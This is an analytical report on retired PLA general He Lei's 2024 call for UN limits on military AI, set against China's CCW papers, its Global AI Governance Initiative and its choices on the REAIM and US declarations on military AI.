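# He Lei's Call for International Rules on Military AI and China's Arms-Control Positions

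## He Lei and China's official positions on military AI, 2018 to 2023

He Lei is a retired lieutenant general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's ruling Communist Party. In September 2024, he called on the United Nations to restrict the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war.

From 2013 to 2018, He Lei was vice-president of the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's main research institution. While there, he twice led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. He met Singapore's defence minister at the 2017 conference, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Singapore and China Reaffirm Defence Ties on Sidelines of 16th Shangri-La Dialogue* (2017). *PLA general to lead delegation at 2018 Shangri-La Dialogue* (Zhang, 2018) reported that China's defence ministry had chosen him again the next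 year. By 2019 he had left the academy, but a military insider quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China to send defence minister to Singapore security conference* expected him to join that year's delegation under the defence minister. *PLA wants to join hands with US for better bilateral ties* (Zhao, 2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, described him as a retired officer who often speaks for China at international conferences.

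Zhao interviewed He Lei at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, China's regular international security conference. The China Association for Military Science and the China Institute for International Strategic Studies organise it. He Lei's link with the forum goes back at least to 2018, when he invited Singapore's defence minister to attend, according to *Inaugural ASEAN-China Maritime Exercise Enhances Confidence and Practical Cooperation* (2018) from Singapore's Ministry of Defence.

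He Lei is retired and holds no post from which he could commit China to anything. He was not near the top of the hierarchy while he served, either. *China dispatches low-level official to security conference* (2018) described the delegation he led that year as "low-level". In his 2024 remarks to Zhao, he told reporters what message the Chinese military would send to the American military, then offered the US representative a suggestion that he marked as personal. Since a state newspaper printed all of this, it is fair to infer that the authorities were content for foreigners to hear it. Evidence of what China has proposed has to come from the documents its diplomats submitted, which for the years before 2024 are also much fuller than the published record of He Lei's own views on AI.

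### Basic terms and the forum in Geneva

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to command decisions and weapons. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) follows the International Committee of the Red Cross in defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some air defence systems and guided missiles have automated parts of their targeting for decades.

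The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI and autonomous systems are central. Bode and colleagues cite China's 2019 defence white paper as a sign that Beijing sees an advantage in military AI as the way to win such a war. Kania reported in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the PLA was already pursuing drone swarms, AI for electronic warfare and AI support for commanders.

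States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a Tsinghua University report on the politics of "human control", Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) list five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and moved to a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. As Bode and colleagues note, its only tangible outcome by early 2023 was a set of eleven non-binding guiding principles agreed in 2019.

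### The 2021 position paper

On 13 December 2021 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's sixth review conference. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2021), he called it China's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI and the first of its kind within the CCW. The paper covered all military AI, while the experts' group had been debating only weapons that choose their own targets.

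The text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), groups China's requests under eight headings:

1. Strategic security: countries, "especially major countries", should develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. They should not seek absolute military advantage, and they should avoid miscalculation, escalation and damage to the global strategic balance.
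2. Military policy: states may develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence but must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. China opposes the use of a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security.
3. Law and ethics: new weapons and methods of warfare should comply with international humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians and limits how armies fight. States should reduce collateral casualties and prevent misuse. On ethics, the standard is "national or regional" norms.
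4. Technological security: weapons must be under human control, and states must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. States should also protect AI data and restrict its military use.
5. Research and development: states should practise self-restraint, build human–machine interaction into the whole life cycle of a weapon, train operators, and treat a human being as the final bearer of responsibility.
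6. Risk control: states should regulate military AI by tier and category, avoid the premature use of technology that could have serious consequences, and limit proliferation.
7. Rule-making: through dialogue with one another and with companies, researchers and international organisations, states should work towards a "universal international regime" and norms that rest on broad consensus.
8. International cooperation: developed countries should help developing ones to govern AI. States should not draw ideological lines or stretch the idea of national security, and they should remove man-made barriers in science and technology.

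Li's speech was sharper than the paper in one respect. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quoted him as saying that "great powers" should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems. In the paper, China asks "major countries" to develop and apply military AI with care, and uses the word "self-restraint" only in a later heading addressed to everyone. China names no country, and "major countries" plainly includes China, but the complaints about hegemony and absolute advantage most obviously fit the United States. Bode and colleagues argue that Chinese concern is mainly geopolitical: many Chinese analysts watched the United States defeat Iraq quickly in the first Gulf War and conduct drone campaigns after 2001, and came to see it as the front-runner in this technology. On that reading, rules on military AI are partly a way to hold a stronger rival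 in check. The eighth heading fits the same pattern, since China is defending its own access to technology when it objects to technological barriers.

None of the paper's eight headings contains a binding obligation or a way to check whether a state complies. There is no draft treaty text, no inspection or reporting duty, no deadline and no body to hear complaints. Several of the requests would be impossible to verify anyway, because nobody can measure from outside whether a state is seeking "absolute" advantage or has restrained itself enough. The demand for human control comes closest to a rule, but China does not define it. It could mean a person "in the loop", who approves each attack, or a person "on the loop", who supervises a machine that attacks by itself and can step in. Bode and colleagues point out that operators of existing air defence systems often have only a short time to veto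 an attack. The paper leaves open whether that satisfies "human suspension at any time", especially since it asks states to make efforts towards suspension and does not require them to achieve it.

Abroad, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish", on the ground that a reader first wants to know whether China intends to build such weapons. That is too harsh by the standard of what other powers were publishing at the time. Zhu and colleagues group the paper with NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 and the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy of June 2022, and describe all three as attempts to strengthen oversight through soft ethical rules. The criticism is fairer if one takes Li's claim to be proposing regulation at face value. China (2025) still cited the paper in a submission to the CCW four years after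 publishing it.

### A separate line on autonomous weapons

On autonomous weapons China has gone further and has talked of a legal ban. The difficulty lies in what the ban would cover.

In December 2016 China told the CCW that it supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, modelled on the one on blinding lasers. In its next paper, in April 2018, China dropped that support and instead defined the weapons by five features. On 13 April, the last day of that month's meeting, the Chinese delegation announced that it wished to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners added China to their list of states in favour of a ban, which then had 26 names. When they asked the delegation what it meant, it said it supported a ban on use but not on development or production (Wareham, *Report on Activities*, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Kania noted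 that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements are compatible, because a state can build and test a weapon that it has offered never to use.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gave the position its fullest form. In 2018 the five features had defined autonomous weapons as such. In 2022 China used them to mark off one class within a larger group. It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

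- it carries a sufficient lethal charge;
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

China then suggested that states could work towards a legal instrument, again modelled on the ban on blinding laser weapons, to prohibit weapons with all five characteristics. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it always remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the main principles of humanitarian law: distinguishing fighters from civilians, keeping civilian harm in proportion, and taking precautions. Each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

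A loitering munition can illustrate how China's tests work. It is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Bode and colleagues name three Chinese models, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. In an imaginary example, the crew sets a search area and a target profile, such as the radar signature of an air defence battery, and launches the munition. It then selects a target and strikes without human approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. The table shows how China's tests apply to this munition and to two more dangerous versions.

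| China's 2022 test | Crew can abort by radio | No radio link after launch | No radio link, and it strikes anything it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | Yes |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No | No | No |
| Has all five characteristics | No | No | No |
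| Could count as "acceptable" | Yes, if it complies with the law | No | No |

The version in the last column would kill anyone in its path and could not be recalled, but it falls outside China's proposed ban because its software does not learn. The ban covers only one of the 32 possible combinations of answers to its five yes-or-no tests. This version is not "acceptable" either, and the paper has no specific rule for weapons in the wide gap between China's two classes. Existing humanitarian law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so using this version would be unlawful with or without a new protocol.

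### Does the ban cover anything?

Critics have made this objection since 2018. Kania observed that the definition would exclude any weapon with even limited human involvement or a failsafe to shut it down, so a ban could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising everything outside it. She also found a much broader definition in the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, which describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That definition would cover all but the most indiscriminate version of the munition above. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relation between operator and machine. Gerald Mako, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), adds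 that when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous, it becomes harder to say which commander is responsible for an unlawful strike, and China's threshold does not cover these weapons. By his account, the threshold had not changed by the end of the 2025 sessions.

China also gives up little by making this offer. Kania describes a Chinese command culture that values central control and hesitates to trust even human subordinates with much discretion, and a military with that culture has little use for a weapon it cannot switch off.

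The main reply comes from Chinese delegates to the experts' group. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed them. The delegates did not regard the definition as narrow, and they thought rapid technical progress could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, above all in advanced countries such as the United States. This partly answers the charge that the ban concerns science fiction, but it does not explain why a weapon without human oversight must also be unstoppable, indiscriminate and capable of learning before states prohibit it.

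China itself makes a different argument in its 2022 working paper. It says that a weapon system observes, orients, decides and acts, and that autonomy at one of these stages does not necessarily make the system's effects indiscriminate. A reconnaissance drone that flies itself, for example, harms nobody. A general prohibition would therefore restrict legitimate defence and peaceful technology as well as the dangerous weapons. This is a good argument against banning all autonomy, but a weaker one for requiring all five features, because a ban on weapons that select and kill people without supervision would not cover the reconnaissance drone.

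In China's defense, its wording is a little looser than its critics allow. China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five, and it asked for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution. This leaves room to negotiate, though requiring a weapon to meet more conditions would narrow the ban further. The precedent China chose, the blinding-laser protocol, is also narrow. Zhu and colleagues explain that it prohibits lasers meant to blind people permanently but does not prohibit other military lasers, and they warn against inferring from it that states will accept a complete ban on autonomous weapons. China was also at least willing to discuss a treaty in 2018, when, by Wareham's account, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law.

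The significance of that willingness depends on whether China pushes for the treaty, and there is little sign that it will. Bode and colleagues, who sat in on the Geneva meetings, saw no clear urgency in the Chinese delegation and found no public Chinese law against developing such weapons. Even if China did push for a treaty, compliance would be hard to verify. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive responded that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes a button, and outsiders have not been able to determine which account is right. If investigators cannot tell whether a person chose the target, they are unlikely to be able to show that software evolved beyond what its makers expected.

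### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping restated China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative. He announced it on 18 October 2023 in a speech to the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to China's Foreign Ministry in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Within days China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General as an official document (China, 2023).

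China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is mostly about civilian AI, covering personal data, discrimination, open-source technology and the place of developing countries. In its one sentence on armed forces, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to the research, development and application of military AI. The adjectives "prudent" and "responsible" and the singling out of major countries come straight from the first heading of the 2021 paper. Absolute military advantage, hegemony, the suspension of weapons and human responsibility for their use are missing. China also demands that AI always remain under human control, but it does so in a passage on risk testing and the duties of developers and does not repeat the demand in the military sentence. Mako nevertheless credits the Initiative with stressing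 human oversight in military applications.

The Initiative omits most of the 2021 paper's material on the conduct of war and adds nothing new on the subject. It does add Xi's authority and a venue. China submitted the 2021 paper to a weapons conference, and the paper referred to a universal regime without specifying who would run it. In 2023 China backed discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, with a remit covering development, security and governance. The Initiative does not specify whether "security" includes military activity.

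## Declarations on military AI that China joined or refused, February 2023 to September 2024

Other governments were already writing texts on military AI outside the United Nations when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Between February 2023 and September 2024, China joined the first of three such texts and stayed out of the other two. None is legally binding, so China's choices had little to do with legal risk.

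### The Call to Action in The Hague

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. It dealt with every military use of AI, not only autonomous weapons.

The summit ended with a 25-point Call to Action, which does not restrict any weapon. In the text published by REAIM (2023), endorsers say they will work to ensure that humans remain "responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. They stress human oversight but acknowledge that people have limited time and capacity to exercise it. They invite states to write national strategies, train personnel and share lessons. They also acknowledge that a state may fall behind its rivals if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if it adopts it too early.

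China endorsed the Call. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, put the number of signatories at more than 60. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) issued a country list with the Call but gave no total in its announcement. Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, gives the better figure of 57 of the 80 governments present. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* also gives 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

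Endorsement meant less than a signature usually does because, according to Boulanin, who attended, participating states counted as endorsers unless they opted out. Some delegations complained that a small group of mainly Western states had drafted the text and circulated the final version too late for proper study. But India, Brazil and South Africa decided not to endorse it, so China could have done the same.

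Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led its delegation. According to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, he repeated the 2021 paper's objections to absolute military advantage, hegemony and man-made barriers in technology. He also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries. China endorsed the Call although none of these points appear in it in those terms.

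### The US Political Declaration

At the same summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented an American text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), few states endorsed the first version, and the United States revised it to attract more. It removed a passage on AI in nuclear command and control because some governments thought the passage legitimised nuclear weapons.

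The revision also loosened the language on control. Sterling quoted the February proposal as calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI weapons, a phrase missing from the November text. The February version also called on states to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, according to the partial reprint in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November text lists this ability as one example of a suitable safeguard.

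The final version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains ten measures. States should take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, reduce unintended bias, and train users not to over-trust machines. They should define what each system is for and test it throughout its life. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures.

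Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks, an army legal adviser, stress in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the Declaration adds no obligations under international law. They also explain that its auditing measure concerns only a state's own defence personnel. Joining would therefore not have given foreigners a right to inspect China's systems.

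The Declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 states that had joined the United States. The list includes Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, as well as Libya, Malawi and Morocco, but not China. Palayer and Bruun count 58 endorsers by the end of 2024.

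The explanation in the press came from analysts, not Chinese officials. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, reported their view that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. The interest in multilateral discussions fits Tan's speech. Reluctance to limit military options is a less convincing explanation, because the Declaration rules out no weapon and leaves each state to judge its own compliance.

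The political drawbacks of joining were probably larger. Under the Declaration, the endorsing states decide how to refine the measures or add new ones, so China would have joined a group whose founding text was American. The US government had also presented the Declaration as a contrast with China. In written answers to the news site Breaking Defense in March 2023, the U.S. State Department (2023) set American transparency against "the opaque policies of Russia and China".

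### Wu Qian's answer of 30 November 2023

That November, media reports suggested that China and the United States might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI. When a reporter asked about the reports on 30 November, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian neither confirmed nor denied them, and he did not mention the United States.

In the defence ministry's transcript, Wu cited the Global AI Governance Initiative and China's papers at the UN, and repeated China's usual calls for prudence and respect for other countries' sovereignty. He said China was ready to work with different parties towards a consensus on norms for military AI, to prevent the misuse of weapons and ensure human control over them. The Initiative's sentence on military AI had dropped the demand for human control. In Chinese, Wu said that the weapons should "always" remain under human control, but the official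 English version omits "always". His answer is evidence of China's general position, but not of a bilateral deal.

### The Blueprint for Action in Seoul

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that more than 90 governments attended the ministerial meeting and 61 states supported the outcome, the Blueprint for Action. Palayer and Bruun later gave a figure of 63, perhaps because the Blueprint stayed open to new endorsers. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, while China, India and Israel took part in the summit without endorsing it.

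REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) sets out the Blueprint's 20 points. Endorsers affirm that humans remain responsible for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. They encourage legal reviews, confidence-building measures and exchanges of information, and they commit to further talks on testing and national oversight. Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that officials at the summit considered the Blueprint more action-oriented than the Hague text, but Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, describe its proposals as "relatively unrestrictive".

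The Blueprint does not ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons, although Fortune ran an Agence France-Presse report under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). In part of one point, endorsers call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the document as a whole, and the report does not show that this passage was the reason.

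Chinese officials did not give a reason. The embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to the agency's questions. Klare and Liang report that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, did not explain the decision but said that China would "remain open and constructive" in working with others. In Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), she describes China's aim as consensus through dialogue and an "open, just and effective" mechanism for security governance. Her wording may hint that China found the REAIM process not open or just enough, but she did not say so.

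### What China could accept in The Hague and not in Seoul

Since Chinese officials gave no reason, the best evidence is in the texts themselves.

| | Call to Action, The Hague | US Declaration, November 2023 version | Blueprint for Action, Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Endorsers | 57 | 45 plus the United States at launch | 61 at the summit |
| Human control | Human responsibility and oversight | Human chain of command; safeguards such as deactivation | Human responsibility; "human judgement and control over the use of force" |
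| Nuclear weapons | No mention | No mention | Human control and involvement in decisions on their use |
| Who develops the rules | States, companies, researchers and others; no mention of the UN | The endorsing states | REAIM, UN forums and the US Declaration side by side |
| China's decision | Joined | Stayed out | Did not join |

Human control in general is the least likely obstacle. China had asked for it in 2021, and the Seoul wording is no stricter.

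The nuclear passage is a more plausible reason because it was new. It is also broad, covering actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as carrying one out, so it could apply to software that sorts early-warning data for a leader. A nuclear power might dislike making a public commitment about such systems. But this cannot explain China's absence from the US Declaration, because the revised version that opened for endorsement no longer mentioned nuclear weapons.

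An objection to American authorship would explain both decisions. In point 19 of the Blueprint, endorsers acknowledge the US Declaration alongside the Geneva experts' group and other UN bodies, and stress that these efforts should complement one another. If China had endorsed the Blueprint, it would have recognised the Declaration, which it had stayed out of ten months earlier, as part of the common framework. The Hague text did not mention the Declaration. China accepted that text, so Western drafting alone was evidently not enough to make it refuse.

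China may also have disliked point 6, on "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". The same point protects fair access to AI only outside the military domain. China has long complained of technological barriers and could easily have read this as support for export controls.

A later UN vote helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. The Netherlands and South Korea took the Blueprint's main ideas to the General Assembly in a resolution that did not mention weapons of mass destruction. States adopted it in December 2024 with 159 votes in favour. Russia and North Korea voted against and five states abstained, and Palayer and Bruun list China in neither group. This suggests that China had no deep objection to most of the Blueprint's content. The vote does not show whether the change of forum or the missing nuclear passage mattered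 more, because both changed at once.

### Voluntary declarations or UN rules

The most developed Chinese case against voluntary declarations comes from scholars. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi, who helped write the Tsinghua report on "human control", argue in a separate commentary published after the Hague summit that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" to build their own advantage. They also argue that the two use their dominance of international bodies to form small circles that exclude China.

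The strongest version of the argument is that an advanced military can write down what it already does and call it responsible. Because the rules apply to conduct rather than equipment, that military gives up no weapons and keeps its lead. Other countries must then meet a standard they did not write or look irresponsible. Zhu and Su add that the United States has more technology, management experience and real operations to learn from, so it will have procedures before any other country, including its allies. They think it is unfair for American officials to criticize China for taking longer.

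American sources support part of this. The U.S. State Department wrote that the Declaration "builds on existing U.S. Defense Department policy and practice". Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's measure on bias to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, made a similar complaint, telling Sterling that the Hague statement let states develop military AI as they saw fit, provided they could call it "responsible".

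The claim about exclusion is weaker. Organisers kept Russia out of both summits over its invasion of Ukraine, but China attended both, and Jenkins said the United States was open to working with any interested country. Still, being allowed to join a finished text does not give a country a share in writing it, while every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly. The preference for rules on conduct is not purely Western, since Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, defended that approach at the Hague summit, as Zhu and Su themselves report.

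Western states reply that the UN process cannot yet produce rules. In its March 2023 answers, the U.S. State Department argued that states in Geneva still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It argued that a treaty negotiation would probably fail, whereas militaries could adopt good practices at once. The Geneva group's consensus rule also makes agreement harder.

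China has used that rule to block a text. In May 2023 the chair of the Geneva group proposed describing autonomous weapons in terms close to the Red Cross definition. Boulanin reports that China found the language not clear enough, Russia thought it premature, and the proposal failed.

But the United States and Britain did much the same at that session. The chair also wanted the people responsible for a weapon to be able to interrupt or disable it where feasible. The two governments objected that humanitarian law contains no such requirement, and the group settled on a vaguer sentence that mentioned "control" but omitted the word "human". On this point, China's 2021 request for human suspension at any time was closer to the chair's draft than the American position. The consensus rule is a problem, but Western states have also benefited from it.

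The UN General Assembly can decide by a two-thirds majority rather than by consensus, so no single state can block it. On 1 November 2023 its disarmament committee approved a resolution to put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda, by 164 votes to 5. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour, on condition that the resolution referred to the Geneva group as the main forum. China was one of eight states that abstained, although nine months earlier it had called the UN the main channel for governing AI.

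## He Lei's call for United Nations limits on AI in war, and how foreign analysts read it

The only accessible record of He Lei's call is one English sentence in Sunny Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Cheung writes that He Lei called for the United Nations to restrict the use of AI in warfare, and cites a report published on the Chinese site Sina Finance on 13 September 2024, three days after the Seoul summit closed. Searches in Chinese and English have not found that report, so He Lei's own words, his reasons and any specific limits he had in mind remain unknown. He probably made the call at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, where he was speaking on 13 September, but Cheung does not say where he made it.

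The missing wording matters because "restrictions" could translate either *xianzhi*, to limit, or *guifan*, to regulate or set norms for. Officials normally use *guifan*, including in the Chinese name of the 2021 position paper. In the defence ministry's transcript of 30 November 2023, a reporter asked about a possible deal to *xianzhi* military AI, and the ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, answered in terms of *guifan*. If He Lei said *xianzhi*, he went further than Wu had, but if he said *guifan*, he was repeating the official line, which sounds firmer in the English translation.

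No other remark by He Lei on AI has turned up, though he may well have made some. Speakers had already raised the subject at the forum. Huang reports in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more* that another retired Chinese general told an earlier meeting that sending robots to fight would spare soldiers but also make war easier. The International Committee of the Red Cross also prepared a text for the forum, *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*. In September 2025 You Guangrong, a researcher at He Lei's old academy, called for countries to govern AI together because unmanned and AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military and civilian uses, China Daily reported. He Lei's own published comment that month was about a military parade. He said in *Lt. Gen. He Lei* (2025), a brief item from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, that China develops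 its armed forces to safeguard peace.

### What he said about the United States

His remarks on relations between the Chinese and US militaries are much better documented. In October 2023 a Chinese reporter asked him what signal he wanted to send to the Americans at that year's forum. In CGTN's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2023) he answered as "an expert representative of the Chinese military". He welcomed the American guests, stressed the importance of military relations and asked both sides to carry out what their presidents had agreed. He said military relations could return to normal only if the United States corrected its "wrongdoings" over Taiwan and the South China Sea and guaranteed that it would not interfere again.

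He took a warmer tone a year later, telling reporters on 12 September 2024 that the two militaries should be friends and partners, Zhao reported. He was pleased that the Pentagon had sent a more senior official than in 2023, and took this as a sign that Washington wanted to communicate. He hoped the visit would improve contact between senior commanders and help both sides manage risks and avoid misjudgment.

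Li and Guo (2024) interviewed him the same day for *China welcomes diverse opinions at BXF, seeks harmony while upholding core interests*. They asked about a recent meeting in Beijing between Zhang Youxia, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser. He Lei called the meeting a positive step and said that any discussion was better than none, though China watched actions as well as words. He set no preconditions for talks, but he conceded nothing on Taiwan and called the one-China principle the foremost red line in US-China relations.

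On 13 September, He Lei spoke at a session on how China and the United States should get along. According to Global Times' *China, US must strengthen risk management* (2024), he said China did not want the two countries to treat each other as main rivals. If the United States insisted on competing, he said, the contest should be like a race with each runner in a separate lane, not a boxing match in which each side tries to knock the other down, and nobody should set traps.

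He Lei's speech, as Global Times reported it, mentioned neither chips nor AI, so it does not directly support reading the race image as a complaint about American controls on advanced computer chips. Other Chinese speakers make that complaint openly. During the 2025 forum, the analyst Zhu Qichao told Guo (2025) that some countries wage "chip wars" and monopolise the best technology.

He Lei also used "risk management" differently from American officials, who usually mean hotlines, rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, and other procedures that work while a dispute continues. He agreed that it has many aspects, but he put first the risks to China's core interests, such as Taiwan and the South and East China Seas, and said that nobody may violate the most central of these interests. On this view, the surest way to prevent a crisis is for the United States to stay out of these disputes.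 An agreement on AI accidents would be risk management in the American sense, because it would be useful whoever is right about Taiwan. It is unclear from his remarks whether he would support one while the Taiwan dispute lasts. In these interviews he asked for military dialogue in general and did not propose talks on AI.

In a 14 September interview, CGTN's *Lt. Gen. He Lei* (2024), He Lei said China firmly opposed nuclear war and proliferation but had never been afraid of nuclear war. He said China built its nuclear weapons to defend itself and break the nuclear monopoly, and that its nuclear forces have a term for "nuclear counterattack" but none for "nuclear attack". Four days earlier, the states that endorsed the Seoul Blueprint had called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the interviewer did not ask about the Blueprint and He Lei did not mention it.

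### A retired officer in the foreign press

Foreign news reports overstated He Lei's authority. L'Orient Today's *China defence minister calls for 'negotiation' to end Ukraine, Gaza wars* (2024) called him a "senior military official", and an Agence France-Presse caption in Inquirer's *China defense minister calls for 'negotiation' to end Ukraine, Gaza wars* (2024) called him a "Chinese army Lieutenant General". Both descriptions omitted his retirement. Chinese state media were more exact. Zhao called him retired, and Global Times called him a former vice president of the academy. He sometimes made his status unclear himself, for instance by referring to "our Academy of Military Sciences" in the nuclear interview.

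L'Orient Today also reported a different remark, He Lei's statement that China would "crush" any foreign incursion into its territory, including in the South China Sea. He used similar language in CGTN's *PLA has firm determination and strong will to protect national sovereignty* (2024), where he also said that no American weapons could prevent reunification with Taiwan. That coverage presents him as a serving hardliner, while Cheung's sentence presents him as an advocate of arms control. The two descriptions are compatible, but both are incomplete.

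### The call beside China's official texts

He Lei appealed to the UN, as Chinese diplomats had for years. The appeal also suited the Chinese government, which had just declined to endorse the Seoul document, because it let a Chinese speaker support rules on military AI without accepting that text. There is no evidence, however, that He Lei was responding to Seoul or that anyone asked him to.

Taken literally, He Lei's call is stronger than China's official texts, because UN restrictions on AI in warfare would be both broad and firm. In its 2021 paper, China addressed military AI broadly but mostly urged prudence, and the ban it proposed in 2022 was firm but very narrow.

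However, a short summary can easily create this impression. In 2021 the South China Morning Post opened its report on Li Song's speech by saying he had called for international rules "to be imposed" on the military use of AI. That wording is about as strong as Cheung's, yet the paper behind the speech contained no binding obligation. Since He Lei often speaks for China, most likely he repeated the existing position and the details were lost in the retelling.

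The sentence does not specify which uses of AI the UN should restrict, whether the rules would bind states, which UN body would write them or how anyone would check compliance. It also omits two of China's usual themes, human control over weapons and the special duties of major countries. He Lei may have covered all of this in the original.

The effect of a UN limit could depend heavily on its scope. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), by a working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), defines a weapon as an instrument that directly kills enemy forces, destroys their facilities or defends against attack. Its wider category, "weapons and equipment", also includes technical equipment that supports combat. A UN limit on AI weapons in the narrow sense would not cover software that drafts intelligence reports, but a limit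 on AI in warfare might.

China's defence minister, Dong Jun, opened the forum on the day of the Sina report. L'Orient Today quoted him as saying that the idea of national security should not be stretched, so that new technologies could benefit all mankind. The newspaper took this as a likely reference to American efforts to keep advanced technology from China, and reported no proposal from him to limit military AI. He would have been the obvious person to announce a new initiative if Beijing had wanted to launch one that week.

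### Cheung's case that practice shows the opposite

Cheung mentions the call only to dispute its suggestion that Beijing has an interest in reducing the risks of military AI, writing that "the opposite is true". His evidence is that the PLA and Chinese arms companies are using Western technology to adapt AI for military use.

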